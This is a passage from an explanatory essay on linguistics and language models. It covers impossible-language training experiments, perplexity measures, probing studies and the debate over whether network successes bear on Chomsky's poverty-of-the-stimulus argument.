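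To study preferences for the order of modifiers, researchers have taught adults small artificial languages in which each noun had only one modifier, then asked them for phrases with two. Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld report that people usually chose the order common across languages, and that a 2024 study by Alexander Martin and colleagues found the same preference in speakers whose own language goes against it. Those speakers can't have copied the order from their first language, though they might have a general habit of keeping words with related meanings close together. The same test for questions would need speakers whose language forms questions by a linear rule, and Chomsky claims that no such language exists.

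## What a network's success or failure shows about children

If a neural network trained on child-scale text passes a test of a disputed rule, it doesn't follow that a child could learn the rule from similar input. A built-in bias toward human languages might have helped the network. It might also have passed the test without learning the rule that people know. Researchers disagree about how serious these possibilities are, and about how much of linguistics would have to change if both were ruled out.

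### Can a network be neutral?

The linguists Jon Rawski and Jeffrey Heinz pointed out in 2019 that neural networks, like all learners, have some bias. But the test requires only that a network have no bias specific to language, which is possible.

Transformers may not meet even this condition, since engineers designed them to process language. Attention links words that are far apart, as many grammatical rules do, and Dupre thinks it could amount to a hidden preference for nested structure. Chemla and Nefdt (2024), in *No Such Thing as a General Learner*, point to another possible source of bias. Engineers keep the designs that do well and drop the rest, which is something like natural selection.

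Any preference transformers have for language must be fairly weak. The transformers that Yedetore and colleagues trained on speech to children still followed the linear rule more often than the structural one, and the same design also works well on images and sound. But if transformers do favour language, their failures are stronger evidence that children need innate knowledge of grammar, and their successes are weaker evidence that children can learn without it.

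Rawski and Heinz have since questioned whether "general-purpose" means anything here, because every design has its own biases. Futrell and Mahowald reply that by this standard all learners are specialized, which makes the word "specialized" useless. But a learner that is not limited to language might learn human languages most easily. To test this, researchers have to compare how well it learns human languages and other kinds of language.

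### Languages no child would learn

Linguists call a system an impossible language if people could in principle communicate with it but no child would acquire it naturally. Such a language might form questions by reversing the order of all the words, one of Chomsky's examples in *Aspects*. Linguists have no agreed list of impossible languages because they disagree about what all human languages have in common.

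People can still learn rules that linguists call "impossible." Mariacristina Musso and colleagues (2003) taught adults real rules of a foreign language and invented rules that depended on counting words. Futrell and Mahowald point out that the participants learned an impossible version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real one. However, brain scans showed that the two kinds of rule engaged different regions.

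In 2023 Andrea Moro, Matteo Greco and Stefano Cappa argued that networks do not distinguish languages that are possible for humans from those that are not, and so linguists can learn little about human language from them. That year Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull wrote in the *New York Times* that programs like ChatGPT learn "humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility". The only experiment they cited was by Jeff Mitchell and Jeffrey Bowers (2020), who found that recurrent networks could learn subject-verb agreement even from partly reversed sentences.

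In *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) tested the claim by rewriting the BabyLM text in a dozen unnatural ways. They trained five copies of the smallest GPT-2 model on each rewritten text and on ordinary English. The table illustrates the main changes with whole words, but the researchers moved tokens, so a scramble could also split a word.

| Change to each sentence | "He cleans his very messy bookshelf" | Result |
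|---|---|---|
| New random order every time | messy his bookshelf He very cleans | Hardest |
| One fixed scramble for each sentence length | very He bookshelf cleans messy his | Next hardest |
| Scramble within groups of three | his He cleans bookshelf very messy | Much closer to English |
| Every other word first, then the rest | He his messy cleans very bookshelf | Much closer to English |
| Reversed | bookshelf messy very his cleans He | Close to English |
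| Verb ending placed four words after the verb | He clean his very messy bookshelf S | Almost level with English |

They measured difficulty by perplexity, which converts the average surprisal of a token back into a number of options:

perplexity = 2^(average surprisal in bits)

An average of 5 bits gives a perplexity of 32, so the next token is as hard to predict as a choice among 32 equally likely options. English, or a version of it with a matching extra marker, had the lowest perplexity in every comparison.

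For the moved verb endings, where the overall difference was tiny, the researchers also measured the surprisal of the ending itself. The networks predicted the ending better in the control version, where it came directly after the verb, as in "He clean S his very messy bookshelf", than when it came four words later. They learned the counting rule, but less well than the control version, and they did better when the rule counted tokens than when it counted words.

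Kallini and colleagues attribute the networks' preference to information locality, the tendency for words that help predict one another to appear close together. A network trained to predict the next token benefits from nearby clues. People may too, because they process speech as it arrives. If that explains the results, the networks' bias suits human language but is not specific to it.

### What the scrambled languages prove

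In *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, Bowers and Mitchell (2025) argue that these results show very little. They say any learner would struggle with the two hardest languages, because the hardest had no word order to learn and the next hardest had a different arbitrary order for each sentence length, which is like learning many languages at once. They consider it more important that GPT-2 learned several other impossible languages almost as easily as English, which a good model of a human learner should not do.

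Their objection is right about the random order. Ten different words can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, so shuffling them at random adds up to log₂ 3,628,800, or about 22 bits, of surprisal that no learner could avoid. Under a fixed scramble, however, each English sentence has exactly one scrambled counterpart, so a perfect learner would find the scrambled text no more surprising than English. The networks' extra difficulty with the fixed scrambles therefore comes from how they learn, although the larger number of patterns may explain much of it.

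Futrell and Mahowald reply that every impossible version was harder to learn than English, and that a model can be informative even if it learns more than humans can. Both replies are fair. Contrary to what Chomsky and his co-authors claimed, GPT-2 does not learn everything with "equal facility". But its difficulties hardly match the limits that linguists attribute to people, since it learned reversed English with little difficulty.

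Hunter (2024), in *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones*, found a different problem, in the test of verb endings. Linguists have never claimed that counting rules are unusual compared with rules that put an ending right next to the verb. They claim that when two related items stand apart, human languages define the distance by phrases and never by a number of words. A fair test would therefore compare two ways of moving the ending away from the verb:

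He clean it with a big S red broom. (four words after the verb)

He clean it S with a big red broom. (after the object)

GPT-2's preference for an ending next to the verb could be a preference for short distances, not structure. Hunter's criticism leaves open whether networks would find the phrase-based rule easier. He warns that the experiment would be hard to build because linguists disagree about some phrase boundaries, and software would have to find the boundaries in millions of sentences.

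### Other languages and other word orders

Two teams extended the work beyond English and reached different conclusions. Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in *Anything Goes?*, used about 10 million words of text in each of 12 languages, with the same content in every language. In 11 of them, the real language had a lower average perplexity than all nine scrambled versions throughout training. In Italian, swapping neighbouring tokens made the text very slightly easier to predict, but the difference was not significant. The gaps between real and scrambled languages shrank as training went on.

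*Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (Ziv, Lan and Chemla, 2025) trained GPT-2 on 90 million tokens of Wikipedia in each of nine languages and on six altered versions of each. The real language was easier for the network in only 28 of 54 comparisons, about what chance would give. The network usually did worse when neighbouring words were swapped, but in seven of the nine languages it did no better on the original than on a version with the first and third words of each sentence exchanged.

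The two teams divided text into tokens differently. Yang and colleagues used tokenizers that can break a word into pieces, which scrambling then separates. Ziv, Lan and Chemla treated whole words as tokens, so their scrambling did less damage. They also trained on more text with different settings, and they argue that a real preference should survive such changes. But perplexity is an insensitive measure for some of their languages. Exchanging two words near the start of a 25-word sentence leaves most of it unchanged, so the average hides any difficulty the exchange causes. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (Leivada, Montero and colleagues, 2025) also concludes from the mixed results that perplexity is unreliable.

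Neither team found a clean boundary between all real languages and all impossible ones. Scrambled English was easier for the networks of Yang and colleagues than ordinary Russian, Turkish or Arabic. This is limited evidence, because languages differ in perplexity for reasons unrelated to grammar, such as how much information each word carries.

Related research examines word orders that are merely rare or unattested. Yang and colleagues rearranged noun phrases in four languages, producing sentences like "She enjoyed books three the fantastically interesting a lot." The new orders, including two found in no known language, were at least as easy for networks to predict as the originals, probably because the rearrangement imposed a single order and removed exceptions such as "a beautiful five days". But in new sentences, networks trained on the two unattested orders preferred their own order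 less reliably than networks trained on natural text did.

Xu, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Learn Typologically Implausible Languages?*, altered English and Japanese to break common word-order patterns, such as the tendency of languages that put the verb before the object to use prepositions. The networks often struggled with the altered versions. Xu and colleagues reason that if transformers without language-specific bias favour common patterns, people's preference for them probably comes from general-purpose learning too. They also warn that errors in the altered text might explain part or all of the difference.

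Later work makes this inference look weaker. Arzt, Hanbury and Blevins (2026), in *Left-Branching Transformers Excel at Right-Branching Languages*, generated 192 artificial languages by combining the six possible orders of subject, verb and object with five two-way choices about other phrases. GPT-2-style networks learned relative clauses more easily before the noun than after it, although about four times as many human languages put them after. On real languages with plenty of training text, networks did best with subject-verb-object languages like English and worst with subject-object-verb languages like Japanese, although subject-object-verb is the most common order in the world's languages. Arzt and colleagues attribute the advantage of subject-verb-object languages to the amount and quality of text available. Because the networks' preferences change so much with the data, they are a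 poor basis for conclusions about human nature.

Even a reliable preference for one pattern would show only that the other is harder to learn, not why it is absent from human languages. Small differences in difficulty can add up over generations. If everyone began with the harder pattern, one in a hundred of its remaining users switched to the easier one in each generation, and nobody switched back, only about 13 percent of speakers would still use the harder pattern after 200 generations, or roughly 5,000 years. For this reason, Ziv, Lan and Chemla recommend combining learning experiments with models of how languages change, which none of these studies has done.

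### Too different or too similar

Dupre describes a tension for researchers who use networks to study human language. They would like networks to learn human languages more easily than impossible ones, but a network that shares the biases nativists attribute to children is no evidence that children can learn without those biases. Dupre says that to escape this problem, empiricists must show both that networks learn human languages more easily and that they do so because of general constraints on finding patterns and compressing information. Information locality is the best candidate so far for such a constraint, but nobody has shown that it leads networks to learn structural rules.

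If Moro, Greco and Cappa are right that networks are open to impossible languages, networks are less like children, which is a problem for anyone who uses them as models of the child. It is a less serious problem for the narrower question of whether children's input contains enough evidence. A learner open to impossible languages has more rival rules to exclude than a child who never considers them. If it still found the right rule in child-scale text, the evidence in the text would have to be strong. Their claim would therefore make a network's success more damaging to the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument.

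A network's failure can be evidence that children have something it lacks. Bowers and Mitchell note that networks learn some impossible languages easily and need far more text than infants, and conclude that networks lack children's innate biases. This explains both facts naturally and fits the networks' poor results on yes/no questions. But the child's advantage need not be specific to language, just as the efficiency gap in vocabulary need not be.

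### Passing a test and knowing a grammar

Dupre argues that a network with no language-specific bias could learn from a child-sized amount of text, get every test sentence right and still not know what speakers know. Test scores measure what a network does (its performance), whereas the poverty of the stimulus concerns what people know (their competence). If a network perfectly sorted good yes/no questions from bad ones, that would show that text contains enough information to sort them, but not that it contains enough to learn the rules and structures people use to ask and understand them.

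Dupre also doubts that networks will end up with the same rules. Training favors a compact way of capturing patterns in text, and those patterns come from grammar but also from speakers' beliefs, purposes and memory limits. The most compact way of capturing them all may not represent grammar separately. Linguists also use evidence from other languages, child development and the brain to choose between grammars, and training uses none of this evidence.

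People struggle with sentences that have clauses nested in the middle, such as "The mouse that the cat that the dog chased bit died", but linguists attribute this to working memory rather than grammar. The difficulty grows with each added clause and eases when the innermost clause contains a pronoun. "John ate apple the", however, is ungrammatical, and more time or memory doesn't make it acceptable. Ziv and colleagues see no reason to think that more time or memory would change a network's behaviour in the way it would change a person's.

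Researchers infer children's knowledge from behaviour too. Crain and Nakayama inferred the rules from the questions children asked, and Ambridge and colleagues drew a different conclusion from similar questions. A demand for more than correct behaviour therefore applies to children as well as networks. It also gives nativists a second argument. Two grammars might accept exactly the same sentences but give them different structures. If people have one of those structures, they could not have learned which one from any list of acceptable sentences.

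### Looking inside the network

The best reply to Dupre's doubts comes from research on what networks represent internally. In a probing study, researchers train a second, usually simple, program to read a grammatical property, such as whether the subject is plural, from a network's internal state. If the program succeeds, the network's state contains that information, though the network may not use it. Interventions like those on filler–gap sentences show whether the information also affects the network's behaviour. Dupre accepts that such methods could show more than test scores do.

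Kallini and colleagues tested how the networks they had trained with moved verb endings tracked the subject's number. They gave a network the start of a sentence with a singular subject, replaced part of its internal state with the state from the plural version, and checked whether it now predicted a plural ending. In early layers, the replacement worked at the subject's position. In later layers, it worked at the last position before the ending, so the network had carried the information forward. The mechanism was the same whether the ending stood next to the verb or four tokens or words later. A network can thus have an orderly internal mechanism for a rule that no human language uses, so finding such a mechanism doesn't show that the network's grammar is human.

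Boguraev and Mahowald offer stronger evidence, because they found one mechanism that handles gaps both in ordinary questions and in phrases joined by "and". They also looked for what blocks it. They took eight phrases in which people readily accept a gap, such as "looked down and saw", and eight in which they don't. They then trained an intervention to make a network treat the unacceptable phrases like the acceptable ones, and it also worked on phrases left out of the training. Across the whole range of phrases, a phrase's position along the direction they had found in the network's internal state also tracked how strongly the network expected a gap there.

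This blocking is much closer to knowledge of a rule than a high test score is, although it comes in degrees, whereas traditional accounts of islands treat the ban as absolute. Futrell and Mahowald accept that networks' analyses of sentences can be wrong and don't always generalize as people do. They also question whether Dupre's standard is right. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, they treat grammatical structures as "real patterns", which describe and predict behaviour without matching any single mechanism. For example, people believe that the moon isn't made of cheese even if they have never thought about it, and presumably no particular part of the brain stores that belief. If grammar is like this, a person and a network could have the same grammar without computing it in the same way.

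Nativists who think the mind literally represents rules will not accept this. The linguist Philip Resnik imagines aliens who learn a human language by reading everything ever written, and asks why their brains should work like ours. Futrell and Mahowald answer that scientists would still learn a great deal from studying the aliens. That is a good reason to study networks, but if their mechanisms differ from children's, a network's success is evidence about the information in text and shows little about how children use it.

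### Do language models refute Chomsky?

Large language models make very few grammatical errors, and Piantadosi argues that they are the best available theory of human language if scientists judge theories by their predictions. He concludes that linguists should give up ideas central to Chomsky's approach, including the sharp separation of grammar from meaning and the need for innate grammatical knowledge. Dupre notes that this changes the question, because Piantadosi denies that people learn the rules the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument says they learn. Piantadosi would then need another account of the facts those rules are meant to explain, such as islands.

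The linguist Roni Katzir replied in 2023 with three objections, which Ziv and colleagues, including Katzir, later summarized. He argued, first, that language models don't separate competence from performance, as the nested clauses show. Second, they provide probabilities but no separate notion of correctness, so they have no clear way to represent a sentence that is improbable but grammatical. Third, they don't explain why children settle on structural rules, or why nearly every language that linguists have studied closely has such rules.

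The first two objections count against treating a language model as a theory of what speakers know. They don't directly address whether a general-purpose learner could find a rule in a child's input, since a learner might do that even with the wrong theory of memory or probability. The third objection bears on both questions. Piantadosi's evidence does little to answer it, because the fluent models he relies on were trained on far more words than any child hears.

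Chomsky's own objection is that language models don't explain language. In the *New York Times* article, he and his co-authors call it the "deepest flaw" of such programs that they can't say what could not be the case. He had made the same point in an email to the psychologist Gary Marcus, imagining a physicist whose theory is "Anything goes". That theory would be consistent with every observation but would explain none of them, because it rules nothing out. This is a serious objection to treating language models as theories of human language, since a device that could learn human languages and their impossible variants equally well could not explain why only the first kind exist. But the experiments on scrambled English show that GPT-2 does not learn both kinds equally well, and a model can reveal how much evidence a text contains without being a theory of human language.

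Futrell and Mahowald set out a middle position in *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models* (2025), and defended it against 25 commentaries the following year. They hold that linguistic theory still gives the best account of what speakers know, and that language models don't replace it. But models do show that a system trained on strings of words can learn to represent nested structure. Futrell and Mahowald therefore think linguists should look for softer and more varied biases in children than the fixed principles Chomsky proposed. Some of these biases might still be innate and even specific to language.

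Some critics found Futrell and Mahowald's position less moderate than it sounds, and Rawski and Heinz compared the pair to a wolf in sheep's clothing. Futrell and Mahowald do think that the models' success favours researchers who explain language through patterns of use, since those researchers have been building systems of this kind since the 1980s. They add that it would be a striking victory for Chomsky's school if networks turned out to have learned the structures his followers propose. Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, goes further and objects to judging models by any one theory of grammar. Children use language skilfully long before they can say whether a sentence is grammatical, so Lupyan sees no reason to demand such judgments of a model.

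### What a proof of possibility can refute

Suppose networks prove only that something is possible. How much they threaten nativism then depends on which nativist claim is at issue.

| Claim | Effect of a network's success |
|---|---|
| No amount of text could teach a general-purpose learner this rule | Refuted, even by a very large model |
| A child's input contains too little evidence for such a learner to find this rule | Refuted for that rule, if the network had no more evidence than a child |
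| Children have an innate language-specific bias | Not refuted, but loses the support it drew from that rule |
| Human languages share structural rules because of an innate bias | Not refuted, because learning one language does not explain what languages have in common |

The first two rows assume that the network has learned the rule itself, so Dupre's objection applies to both. Someone who accepts it could say that the network learned a substitute for the rule and that the evidence for the real rule is still missing. A rebuttal would have to come from interventions on networks trained on child-scale text, and Desai and Nair's work on fillers and gaps did not provide one.

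Piantadosi's claim fails by this standard, because showing that a learner could exist does not show that children are like it. Most of Futrell and Mahowald's position is still tenable, because they present language models as a source of hypotheses about children. Their suggestion that children's biases may be soft and general-purpose remains a hypothesis, and testing it requires evidence from children.
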